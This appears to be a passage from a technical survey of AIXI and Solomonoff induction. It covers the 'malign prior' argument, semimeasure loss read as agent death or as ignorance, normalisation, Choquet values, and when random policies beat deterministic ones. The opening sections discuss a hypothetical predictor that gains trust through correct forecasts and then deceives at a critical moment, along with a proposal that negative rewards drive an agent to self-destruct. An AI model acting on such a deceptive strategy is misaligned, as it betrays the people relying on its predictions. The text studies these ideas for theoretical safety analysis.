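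Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a detailed version. The universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a program that simulates a whole universe from simple laws can have high weight. Some simple universes may produce intelligent beings, who might work out that their universe is simple and that somebody elsewhere may be using a universal prior to make important decisions. If they can control the part of their universe that the program prints as output, they can make it match the other world's data. Their program then gains weight with each correct prediction. At a critical moment they change the output so that the user of the prior makes the decision they want.

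Such a program could compete with an honest one because it may be shorter. Suppose the task is to predict what a certain person will type. An honest program can simulate the person's universe, but it must also specify where the person is in that universe, which may take a great many bits. The beings in the other universe can search for important decisions themselves, so their program need not contain the person's location. Xu compares this to a programming language in which calling an interpreter for another language takes less code than writing the program directly.

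Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then turn deceptive without anyone writing the deception into it. The program contains only the laws, the initial state and an output rule, and the beings work out the strategy for themselves. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program should be longer than one that simply predicts correctly.

In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies according to the number of its living neighbours. Xu estimates that the game's rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for reading the output might take 16 bytes in total, and suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Xu guesses that identifying a particular important decision takes about a million bytes. The beings can also concentrate on the worlds and decisions that interest them. This gains them roughly 30 to 40 bits if only between one in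 a million and one in a billion worlds use a suitable version of the prior, and one decision in a thousand matters.

These figures are guesses. The least certain is the smallest, the eight bytes Xu allows for the starting pattern, because nobody has found a pattern in the Game of Life that evolves intelligence.

Xu expects the beings to look for users whose reference machine gives the beings' own universe a short program. A different machine would change which universes have influence, but it would not obviously remove the influence.

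Solomonoff's error bound does not rule out any of this, because it does not limit when mistakes occur. A program can predict well for years and then fail at a critical moment. For an agent like AIXI, a false forecast about an action it never takes, such as the threat in the dogmatic prior, would not count as a mistake.

Critics have focused on whether the beings could control the output. *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* argues that they could not know which part of their world the program prints. In its example, a small Turing machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That leaves $3^{80}$ possibilities, about $10^{38}$, and the beings have no evidence for choosing between them, however intelligent they are.

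Christiano replied in the comments that the honest program has the same difficulty, because a camera on Earth is also an odd thing for a program to read and takes many additional instructions to pick out. He added that a civilisation could write its message into many places at once, such as the highest-energy events in its universe or clumps of matter the size of stars. It only has to reach more of the likely output rules than an ordinary camera does. The critic answered that acting on a guess about the output has little expected value, so rational beings would rarely do it. They did not resolve this disagreement.

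In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes coming to take the argument more seriously after initial scepticism. Solomonoff induction does not account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It therefore assigns too low a probability to its own position, which favours hypotheses in which somebody has deliberately singled that position out. Wyeth reduces the dispute to whether it is shorter to describe the simulators' universe or to specify the right planet in ours.

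Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, considers a case where the simulators' universe has the same laws of physics as ours. If the simulators run a trillion copies of our world, and each copy has about as much weight as the original, the copies dominate the prediction. Wyeth replies that a program must also specify when the simulators intervene. Few moments have short descriptions, so interventions should become rare, and if none occur, the predictor should eventually assign them a low probability. But this could take many years, because description length grows very slowly with time.

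Wyeth then lists the conditions the argument requires. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life early, since a very late moment may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care strongly about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators whose behaviour they cannot easily predict. Our own universe must be computable and preferably simple. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

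A commenter under Wyeth's post proposes limiting the running time of programs to remove the simulators, and notes that a similar error bound still holds relative to programs within the limit. Another commenter objects that the limit would usually also exclude programs that simulate our own universe, because simulating its physics takes an enormous amount of computation. The predictor would then have to rely on faster programs of unknown character, some of which might have goals of their own.

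Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff induction. Matolcsi imagines an honest superintelligent adviser that must predict whether a war will turn out well. Ordinary evidence favours war, but the adviser also considers whether it is more likely to be in a simulation, where the outcome would depend on what the simulators want. If that reasoning is sound, any predictor that takes simulations seriously can be influenced in the same way, and a better reference machine would not by itself prevent it.

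## Probabilities that sum to less than one

For any choice of reference machine, the probabilities that AIXI's universal mixture $\xi$ gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1 after every history. An agent that multiplies rewards by these probabilities needs a rule for handling the missing probability, and the choice of rule can change which action it takes.

### Why the mixture contains semimeasures

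The gap comes from programs that stop producing output, which no algorithm can filter out. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that no other construction can give a lower semicomputable universal mixture with proper probabilities. If the probabilities were proper, those of all strings of length $t$ would sum to 1. Increasingly tight lower bounds on the probabilities of all these strings except $x$ would then also give increasingly tight upper bounds on the probability of $x$. Combined with the lower bounds for $x$ itself, these would let a program compute the probability of $x$ to any accuracy. The mixture would therefore be computable, which a universal mixture cannot be.

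A computable predictor cannot be universal, because a program can construct a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step the program computes the predictor's probabilities and prints a symbol to which the predictor gives at most 1/2, so the predictor gives the first $t$ symbols a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. A universal mixture gives this program some positive weight $w$, and therefore gives the first $t$ symbols a probability of at least $w$, however large $t$ becomes. Once $2^{-t}$ falls below $w$, the predictor's probability is too small for a universal mixture.

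Sterkenburg traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. He compares using semimeasures to avoid the problem with a standard move in computability theory. No program can list all the computable functions that return an answer for every input. Given such a list $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, the function $g(i) = f_i(i) + 1$ would be computable and would differ from every function on the list. If functions may fail to return an answer, a complete list exists, and $g$ no longer rules it out because $f_i(i)$ may have no value to add 1 to. Allowing semimeasures likewise makes a complete list possible for probabilities. Sterkenburg sees semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity, with any interpretation of the missing probability coming afterwards.

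### Semimeasure loss

The semimeasure loss of $\nu$ at a string $x$ is the probability that goes missing between $x$ and its continuations:

$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{a} \nu(xa) .$$

Dividing by $\nu(x)$ gives the missing share, the conditional probability that $\nu$ leaves unassigned once $x$ has appeared.

Consider a toy machine with four programs of two bits each, so that each has weight 1/4.

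| Program | Output |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 forever |
| 01 | a single 0, then nothing |
| 10 | 1 forever |
| 11 | nothing |

The output begins with 0 with probability 1/2 and with 1 with probability 1/4. The loss before the first symbol is therefore 1/4, the weight of program 11. After a 0, program 00 continues and program 01 does not, so the loss is again 1/4, which is half the probability that the output begins with 0. After a 1 there is no loss. On a universal machine the loss is positive after every string, because some program prints exactly that string and stops.

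### Missing probability as death

An AIXI-like agent needs a percept before it can choose its next action. If the environment returns nothing, the interaction is over. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this the agent's death, and they read the missing share as its probability:

$$1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) .$$

They prove that this definition is equivalent to a more familiar one. Any environment $\nu$ can be extended with a new percept that has reward 0, receives all the missing probability and repeats forever once it appears. The result is a proper environment $\nu'$ with a state that the agent can never leave. Every policy has the same value in $\nu'$ as in $\nu$, because the new percept adds only zeros to the sum. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore acts as if death gave a reward of 0 at every step, although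 its goal doesn't specify that reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* completes the probabilities in a similar way, by assigning the missing part to a symbol outside the alphabet.

The equivalence requires a value function that counts each reward when it arrives, as the recursive Bellman equation does. Hutter's one-line action equation instead multiplies the total reward of a future by the probability of the whole future up to step $m$, so a future that ends early contributes nothing, not even the rewards the agent had already received. Leike and Hutter (2015) give an example in *On the Computability of AIXI*. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then nothing more, but the environment continues. An agent using Hutter's equation values the first action at 0 and picks the second, whereas an agent using the Bellman equation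 picks the first. The two equations agree in every environment whose probabilities sum to one. From here on, "value" means the recursive value given by the Bellman equation.

Because death is worth 0, the sign of the rewards matters. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to end the interaction. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

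Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough, and designers would not have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger the shutdown. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a significant design problem.

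The longer AIXI survives, the lower it estimates its risk of death, even if the true risk is constant. Suppose that the true environment $\mu$ ends with probability 0.1 at every step, and let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be an environment that produces the same percepts but never ends. Each step that the agent survives has probability 0.9 under $\mu$ and 1 under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, apart from factors that both share. If the two start with equal weight, the odds of $\mu$ after 20 steps are $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12 to 1. The agent then gives the true environment a probability of only 11 per cent if only these two are compared. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for $\mu$, and the agent cannot learn from that.

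Martin and colleagues also prove that, for computable $\mu$, the probability AIXI assigns to dying at the next step tends to 0, whether or not $\mu$ is dangerous. This limit is meaningful only if the agent has some chance of surviving forever. With a constant 0.1 risk of death at each step, that chance is 0, though the agent still drifts towards overconfidence at each step.

AIXI gains this confidence in its survival only for the actions that it takes. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never receives a percept that would distinguish a deadly cliff from a harmless one, and it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

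The mathematics does not require interpreting the loss as a chance of death. A program that prints a thousand ones and then stops adds to the loss at that point, whether or not the agent is in danger. Conversely, a program could describe the destruction of the agent's body and go on printing blank percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, reports no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. Sterkenburg objects to interpreting the loss as the probability that the universe ends. The case for a universal predictor rests on the claim that a binary sequence can encode any prediction problem. If so, the sequence could also encode the end of the universe, and the probabilities would not need to sum to less than one to represent it.

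### Solomonoff normalisation

If the gap is only a defect, one can remove it. Solomonoff's method rescales the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(xa) = \nu_{\text{norm}}(x)\, \frac{\nu(xa)}{\sum_{b} \nu(xb)} , \qquad \nu_{\text{norm}}(\text{empty string}) = 1 .$$

This preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the possible next symbols. On the toy machine, the probabilities 1/2 and 1/4 for the first symbol become 2/3 and 1/3. After a 0, the probability of another 0 rises from 1/2 to 1.

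The rescaled mixture $M_{\text{norm}}$ never gives a string less probability than $M$ does, so Solomonoff's error bounds still hold. It also predicts better on some sequences. In one example, every second bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00, and the other bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the normalised predictor learns to predict the repeated bits. More generally, it learns any computable pattern inside an otherwise unstructured sequence. The unnormalised predictor can fail even on repeated bits, because on some such sequences the share of probability it assigns to neither 0 nor 1 keeps returning to a level above 0, so its probability for the correct bit does not converge to 1.

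Until recently nobody knew how fast the normalised predictor learns such patterns. The 2011 proof relied on a result whose only citation was a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find that result in print and give their own proof, with explicit bounds, for patterns that a program can check. They also show that the total error on the repeated bits can be infinite, even though the error on each bit tends to 0. If each error is raised to any fixed power $\gamma > 1$, however, the sum is finite. Similarly, the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, but the sum of their squares is about 1.64.

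If the total error is infinite, the predictor can give the next bit of a pattern a probability near 1 and still give probability 0 to the pattern continuing forever. For a sequence that has contained only zeros, the predicted probability that it will continue with zeros forever approaches 1 as the sequence grows. But suppose that only every second bit is always 0, and that the bits between them are chosen adversarially. The predicted probability of a 0 at the next of these positions still approaches 1, but the probability that they will all be 0 is a product of infinitely many such numbers, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that this product can be 0. Such sequences are rare, since every computable probability distribution gives the set of them probability 0.

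The result is relevant to AIXI in environments where rewards follow a simple rule but observations do not. The agent's own actions do not cause this problem, because they enter the mixture as inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that if a predictor also treats the unstructured bits as inputs, its total error again has a finite bound.

$M$ is lower semicomputable, but its normalised version $M_{\text{norm}}$ is only limit computable. This means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but they may move up and down on the way, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. If $M_{\text{norm}}$ were lower semicomputable, it would also be computable, and a sequence could be constructed to defeat it, as for any computable predictor. Normalisation doesn't make predicting the next symbol any less computable, because the conditional probabilities of $M$ are already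 no better than limit computable, as Leike and Hutter show.

Another way to remove the gap is to discard every program that eventually stops printing and rescale the rest. On the toy machine only programs 00 and 10 remain, so each first symbol has probability 1/2, compared with 2/3 and 1/3 under Solomonoff's method. This makes the mixture harder to compute, and Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine for which it is not even limit computable. Some programs on their machine run a series of searches, printing a 0 each time one succeeds before starting the next. Such a program prints forever only if infinitely many searches all succeed, which is harder to determine than whether a single search will.

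So there is no obviously correct way to redistribute the missing probability. Sterkenburg adds that someone who accepts a predictor that is only limit computable could instead start from a mixture of all limit-computable probability distributions, which has no missing probability.

### Missing probability as ignorance

A third approach leaves the gap in place and treats it as a lack of information. The theory of imprecise probability represents such a state by a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out. Wyeth and Hutter assign to each semimeasure $\nu$ the set of all probability distributions $p$ that satisfy

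$$p(A) \geq \nu(A) \quad \text{for every event } A .$$

On the toy machine, the probability that the first symbol is 0 can then be anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4, because the missing 1/4 could belong entirely to 0, entirely to 1, or partly to each.

To choose an action, the agent needs a single number for each policy. Wyeth and Hutter compute it with the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. The integral is based on a less familiar way of computing an ordinary expectation. Suppose a lottery pays 1 with probability 1/2 and 3 with probability 1/2. The usual method gives $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2} \cdot 3 = 2$. The other method plots the probability that the prize is at least $b$, for each amount $b \geq 0$, and takes the area under the curve. The probability is 1 for amounts up to 1 and 1/2 for amounts between 1 and 3, so the area is $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot \frac{1}{2}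 = 2$.

The second method still works when probabilities sum to less than one. Suppose the lottery pays 1 if the toy machine first prints 0, and 3 if it first prints 1. A prize of at least 1 is certain, wherever the missing probability belongs, but a prize of 3 has a guaranteed probability of only 1/4. The area is therefore $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot \frac{1}{4} = 1.5$. The worst distribution in the credal set assigns the missing 1/4 to the smaller prize, so its expectation is also $\frac{3}{4} \cdot 1 + \frac{1}{4} \cdot 3 = 1.5$. If the two prizes are swapped, the worst distribution assigns the missing 1/4 to printing 1 first, and the result is 2.

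For a quantity $f$ that depends on the whole history, the general formula is

$$\oint f \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \geq b)\, db + \int_{-\infty}^0 \big[\nu(f \geq b) - 1\big]\, db ,$$

where the second integral handles negative values. The loss at a history counts towards the event $f \geq b$ only if every possible continuation of that history satisfies $f \geq b$. For bounded $f$, the integral equals the lowest expectation in the credal set. An agent that maximises it therefore follows a max-min rule: it picks the policy with the best worst case.

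### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which the agent's choice depends on how the missing probability is treated. The agent has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weight at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$, and the weights sum to 1.

An agent that always takes action 1 faces no gap, so its value is 1 under every reading. If it always takes action 2, the interaction survives the first $t$ steps with probability $2^{-t}$. Let $d$ be the reward that a reading in effect assigns to each step from the break onwards. The value of always taking action 2 is then

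$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\big[\,2^{-t} \cdot 2 + (1 - 2^{-t})\, d\,\big] = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2d}{3} .$$

Under the death reading, $d = 0$, so the value is 2/3 and the agent prefers action 1. The older value formula, which counts only histories that never end, would give action 2 a value of 0.

Under the Choquet reading, $d$ is the lowest possible reward, which is 1 here because the only rewards are 1 and 2. The value is then 4/3. The area method gives the same result. A total of at least 1 is certain. Receiving at least one percept has probability 1/2 and guarantees a total of at least 1.5. Receiving at least two has probability 1/4 and guarantees at least 1.75. Adding the strips gives $1 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{4} + \cdots = \frac{4}{3}$. The agent prefers action 2.

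Normalisation raises the probability of a reward after action 2 from 1/2 to 1. The agent then expects a reward of 2 at every step, which corresponds to $d = 2$, and the value is 2. It prefers action 2 because it ignores the risk that the interaction will end. That would be a serious mistake if the risk were real, but the right choice if the missing probability came only from programs that had stopped making predictions.

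### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant $c$ to both rewards makes them $1 + c$ for action 1 and $2 + c$ for action 2. Always taking action 1 is then worth $1 + c$ under every reading.

| Reading | Value of always taking action 2 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Death | $(2 + c)/3$ | 1 if $c > -1/2$, 2 if $c < -1/2$ |
| Ignorance (Choquet) | $4/3 + c$ | 2 |
| Normalisation | $2 + c$ | 2 |

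Under the death reading the two policies are equally good when $1 + c = (2 + c)/3$, which gives $c = -1/2$. Below this value the agent switches to action 2, even while both rewards are still positive. At $c = -0.6$, for example, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, and always taking action 1 is worth 0.4, compared with about 0.47 for action 2. An early end would still lose the agent positive rewards, but the larger reward from action 2 outweighs that loss. At $c = -3$ the rewards are −2 and −1, so an early end benefits the agent by avoiding further negative rewards. Always taking action 2 is then worth −1/3, compared with −2 for action 1.

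Adding the constant reverses the choice because it changes every reward except death's, which stays at 0. In the Choquet integral, the constant also shifts the lowest possible reward, so the value of every policy changes by the same amount. A designer who rejects the death reading can therefore choose the zero point of the reward scale freely, but one who accepts it has to decide what death should be worth relative to everything else.

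In a proper computable environment, the loss tends to 0 along the agent's own history, so the readings come to agree about the policy the agent is following. They can still disagree about actions it has never tried, and the agent compares those actions with its current policy every time it chooses.

### When the worst case equals the standard value

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the standard recursive value if there are finitely many possible rewards and the smallest is 0. The worst continuation of any history is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. So for the usual reward range from 0 to 1, a theorist can keep AIXI's value function without claiming that AIXI expects to die.

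The condition that 0 be a possible reward matters even if the environment never gives that reward. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards in the perilous environment, with nothing else changed, lowers the Choquet value of always taking action 2 from 4/3 to 2/3, and the agent switches to action 1. Shifting the reward scale does not affect the Choquet agent's choices, but changing the range of rewards that its designers allow for can.

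The Choquet value also has better computability properties than the standard value. If the rewards are non-negative and the environment is lower semicomputable, a program can approximate the optimal Choquet value from below. The integral already assigns missing probability the worst outcome, so any probability the program later finds for an actual percept can only raise the total. Under the death reading with negative rewards, finding such probability may lower the total, and the standard value is not lower semicomputable in general. The result for the Choquet value extends to suitable goals other than discounted reward.

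The practical gain is limited so far. The known proof that a program can approximate a nearly optimal version of AIXI in the limit requires only a limit-computable value, so the stronger property does not directly improve that result. Wyeth and Hutter expect the property to help with convergence proofs for AIXI*tl*, a computable variant that limits program length and running time.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that reading semimeasures as imprecise probabilities "does not inherently justify pessimism", meaning that an agent should assume the worst when it lacks information. They suggest looking for a philosophically justified form of normalisation instead. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth counts the computability result as one piece of evidence that pessimism is a natural response to ignorance, and adds that its implications for rationality need further study. But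 being easier to approximate does not make a value the right one to maximise. The worst-case rule is also incautious in the perilous environment, since it recommends the action that may end the interaction.

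## Why AIXI's policy is deterministic, and when randomness does better

AIXI never needs to choose actions at random, because in any environment, some deterministic policy has at least as high a value as any given random policy. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't forget and that the environment doesn't react to the policy itself. If either assumption fails, a random policy can do better than every deterministic one.

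### A random policy as a lottery

An agent with a random policy could make all its random choices in advance. For every history it might encounter, it would independently draw an action using its policy's probabilities and record it in a table, then look up its actions there during the interaction. This would not change the probability of any sequence of actions and percepts. Drawing an action early does not alter its probability, and the agent uses each table entry at most once because the history grows at every step and so never repeats.

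A complete table gives one action for every history, so it is a deterministic policy. A random policy $\pi$ is therefore a lottery over deterministic policies $d$, and its value is the average of theirs:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu} = \sum_{d} \lambda(d)\, V^{d}_{\nu},$$

where $\lambda(d)$ is the probability that the tosses produce table $d$. An average cannot exceed every number that goes into it, so at least one table has a value of $V^\pi_\nu$ or more. With an unlimited future there are infinitely many tables and the sum becomes an integral, but the conclusion is the same.

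In the earlier two-step example, beginning with action 0 was worth 5/3 and beginning with action 1 was worth 4/3. An agent that begins with action 0 with probability $p$ therefore has an expected value of $\frac{5}{3}p + \frac{4}{3}(1-p)$. This is a straight line in $p$, so its highest point is at one end, here $p = 1$, which gives 5/3, compared with 3/2 for a fair coin.

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) constructs a single policy from any finite set of weighted policies. In every environment, its expected reward is the weighted average of theirs. For example, suppose an agent tosses a fair coin once at the start to decide whether to take action 0 forever or action 1 forever. The equivalent single policy takes each action with probability 1/2 at the first step, then keeps repeating the action it took.

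Alexander proves in *Private memory confers no advantage* that an agent performs no better by keeping notes that the environment cannot see, such as the result of that first toss. For any agent with private notes, even randomly written ones, there is an agent without notes that produces every history with the same probability in every environment. If $P^\pi(h)$ is the probability that the note-taking agent $\pi$ produces the actions in $h$ when it receives the percepts in $h$, the agent without notes takes action $a$ after $h$ with probability $P^\pi(ha)/P^\pi(h)$. Notes may still save computation, because the number of calculations needed to work out this ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the history.

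The lottery argument shows that randomness is unnecessary, but not that a best policy exists. If there were infinitely many actions and the $n$th gave a reward of $1 - 1/n$, every action would have a better one after it. This cannot happen when the sets of actions and percepts are finite. Take a sequence of deterministic policies whose values approach the least upper bound over all policies. Infinitely many of them must share a first action, because there are only finitely many to choose from. Only finitely many percepts can follow that action, so infinitely many of these policies also agree on what to do after each of those percepts. Repeating this step defines a single policy that agrees with infinitely many members of the sequence up to any given time. Since the discount weights have a finite sum, rewards in the distant future make almost no difference, so this policy's value equals the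 least upper bound.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves an existence theorem for optimal policies, with policies defined as deterministic. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) allows policies to be random and still concludes that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy.

- The sets of actions and percepts are finite.
- Rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. Without such weights some goals have no best policy at all, as the section on rewards explains.
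- The agent remembers the complete history.
- The environment reacts to the agent's actions and not to the probabilities behind them.

The same reasoning applies to any goal that is linear in the agent's choices, not just a sum of rewards. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for an agent whose score is its best result over several attempts. An agent that remembers its earlier attempts can vary them deliberately, so it doesn't need randomness to make them differ.

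The proof compares policies by their value under a given belief. It leaves open whether an agent would learn more about the true environment by exploring randomly, as in Thompson sampling.

### Ties

A random policy is optimal if it only mixes actions that tie for the highest value. AIXI breaks ties by a fixed rule, but *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the optimal policy as choosing uniformly at random among the best actions. Both approaches achieve the same value, but they behave differently.

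Ties also make AIXI harder to compute. A program that can only approximate values cannot distinguish an exact tie from a small difference, so the action it ranks highest may keep changing. Leike shows that AIXI is by default not even limit computable, but that a policy whose value is within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of the optimum can be. Such a policy may take either action when the two actions' values are close.

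In games such as matching pennies, the exact probabilities with which players randomize matter, because at equilibrium each player's probabilities give the other player's actions equal expected value. Reflective oracles, which a later section introduces, supply those probabilities.

### Agents without memory

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a small example in which a memoryless agent has to randomise. The environment has two states, 1a and 1b, which look identical to the agent.

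| State | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | reward −1, stays in 1a | reward 1, moves to 1b |
| 1b | reward 1, moves to 1a | reward −1, stays in 1b |

If the agent has no memory and cannot see its rewards while it acts, every step looks the same to it, so its only deterministic policies are "always A" and "always B". Under either policy, the agent reaches a state where its chosen action gives −1, and it stays there forever. An agent that chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin has an expected reward of 0 at every step.

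Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the two starting states are equally likely. The expected discounted totals below are not divided by the sum of the weights.

| Policy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | −9 |
| A fair coin at every step | 0 |
| A and B in turn | 9 |
| The better action at every step, for an agent that sees the state | 10 |

These gaps grow in proportion to the rewards. Singh and colleagues conclude that failing to distinguish just two states can reduce an agent's reward by an arbitrarily large amount, and that a random memoryless policy can earn arbitrarily more than any deterministic one.

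The lottery argument fails here because the agent consults the same table entry at every step. Tossing a coin in advance would commit it to "always A" or "always B", with an expected total of −9. If it tosses a coin at every step instead, it can produce sequences such as ABBA, which no memoryless deterministic policy can produce. If the agent takes A with probability $p$ at each step, its expected total is $-9(1-2p)^2$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. In AIXI's setting, by contrast, the value is linear in each action probability.

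Commenters on the LessWrong post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* compare the example to the absent-minded driver, a puzzle that Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997. A driver passes two identical exits and, at the second, cannot remember passing the first. In the usual version, the driver gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. A driver who continues with probability $p$ at each exit has an expected payoff of $4p(1-p) + p^2$. Continuing with probability 2/3 gives 4/3, compared with 0 for always leaving and 1 for always continuing.

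Randomness only partly replaces memory. Alternating A and B is deterministic and earns 9 instead of 0, but the agent must remember which action it took last. An agent with full memory that can see its rewards also expects 9, because it can infer its state from the first reward. AIXI is such an agent, so it has no reason to randomise in this example.

Without memory, there may be no single best policy. In a fully visible environment of this kind, one policy is best from every state. But Singh and colleagues construct an example in which one decision affects the values of two observations in opposite directions, so no fixed memoryless policy is best for both. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

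### Memory that the environment can rewrite

AIXI's environment cannot alter the agent's record of the past. Orseau and Ring (2012) drop this assumption in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. In their setting, the agent's memory at each step is whatever the environment last sent to it. They describe an environment in which every deterministic agent fails.

1. At step 1 the agent acts with an empty memory. The environment returns an observation $o_0$ with reward 0, and $o_0$ becomes the agent's whole memory.
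2. At step 2 the agent acts with $o_0$ in memory. The environment stores this action, $a_2$, and returns $o_0$ again.
3. At every later step the environment compares the agent's action with $a_2$. If they are the same, it returns $o_0$ with reward 0. If they differ, it returns another observation, $o_1$, with reward 1.

A deterministic agent takes the same action whenever its memory contains $o_0$. At step 3 it therefore repeats $a_2$ and receives $o_0$ again. The same happens at every later step, so its average reward is 0. The environment stores the action from step 2 rather than step 1 because the agent chose its first action with an empty memory, and may choose differently once it has $o_0$.

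An agent that picks uniformly among its $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions chooses something other than $a_2$ with probability $1 - 1/|\mathcal{A}|$, which is also its long-run average reward. Orseau and Ring give the average as $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, which is correct only when there are two actions. With ten actions, the average reward in the environment they define is 0.9 per step, not 0.1. The theorem still holds because it only requires an average above 0.

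A pseudo-random number generator would not help if its internal state were part of the memory that the environment resets, because it would produce the same number each time. A reliable clock would help more than a coin, because a deterministic agent that knows the time can take action 0 at step 2 and action 1 at every later step, and receive a reward of 1 each time. As in the two-state example, the coin makes up for information the agent has lost.

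Orseau and Ring conclude that random policies are necessary "in certain universes (perhaps our own)". The theorem supports the claim about certain universes. It applies to our own only if something here both erases an agent's memory and penalises the agent for repeating itself. A physical agent's memory can be changed, but the theorem's environment was designed to defeat deterministic agents.

Orseau and Ring also ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect forged memories. A deterministic agent has one reliable test. It can work out what it would have done at each point in the remembered history, and if the memory contains an action it would not have taken, the memory is false.

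An environment can pass this test by shortening the agent's memory instead of inventing one. It interacts without tampering for, say, ten steps, then deletes the last five from the agent's memory and changes the final observation that remains. Every remembered action is still one the agent would have taken. After 1,000 real steps, the environment has altered the memory 100 times, and the agent remembers only 500 steps. The environment has also observed the agent's responses to situations the agent no longer remembers.

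An agent with a trustworthy watch could detect the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that a watch would not always be enough. In some environments, an agent that maximises reward stops exploring and begins to act in ways that a program can predict. The environment can then write complete false histories of the right length, containing exactly the actions the agent would have taken. For example, it could switch at every step between a past in which every observation was 0 and one in which every observation was 1. The same argument applies to an agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly.

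By contrast, Orseau and Ring expect an environment to deceive a knowledge-seeking agent only finitely often. Such an agent acts to eliminate as many wrong hypotheses about its environment as it can. If its actions were predictable, two environments could differ only in their responses to actions it never takes. It would then never learn which one it was in, which would contradict Orseau's 2011 proof that it does. These arguments are not full proofs, and Orseau and Ring mention a gap in the last one. An environment might use some simple rule to turn a genuine history into a false one, without predicting the agent.

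Randomness makes it harder for an agent to detect a false history. An agent that tosses a coin at every step could have taken any sequence of actions, so it cannot check its history for an action that it would never have taken. Orseau and Ring leave open how a random agent could check its own past.

They also consider an agent that knows its memory may be false. It does not know what time it is, and it needs to work out which environments could have produced its present memory. That depends on its own past actions, which depended on memories that it no longer has. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by treating all action sequences of the same length as equally likely. For deterministic environments $q$ with weights $w_q$, the probability of finding memory $m$ is

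$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_{q} w_q \sum_{t} \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\; \frac{\text{number of sequences } a_{1:t} \text{ after which } q \text{ outputs } m}{|\mathcal{A}|^{t}} ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the sum of the discount weights, so that the weights of the possible times add up to 1.

Suppose there are two actions and the agent finds twenty ones in its memory. One environment writes a string of ones whatever the agent does. Another copies the agent's actions into its memory, and only one of the $2^{20}$ possible action sequences consists entirely of ones. If both environments have the same prior weight, the first is about a million times as likely as the second, given this memory. This conclusion depends heavily on treating all action sequences as equally likely. If the agent would always take action 1, the memory is just as probable under the copying environment. Orseau and Ring suspect that there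 may be no perfect way to assign probabilities to the action sequences.

### Environments that react to the policy

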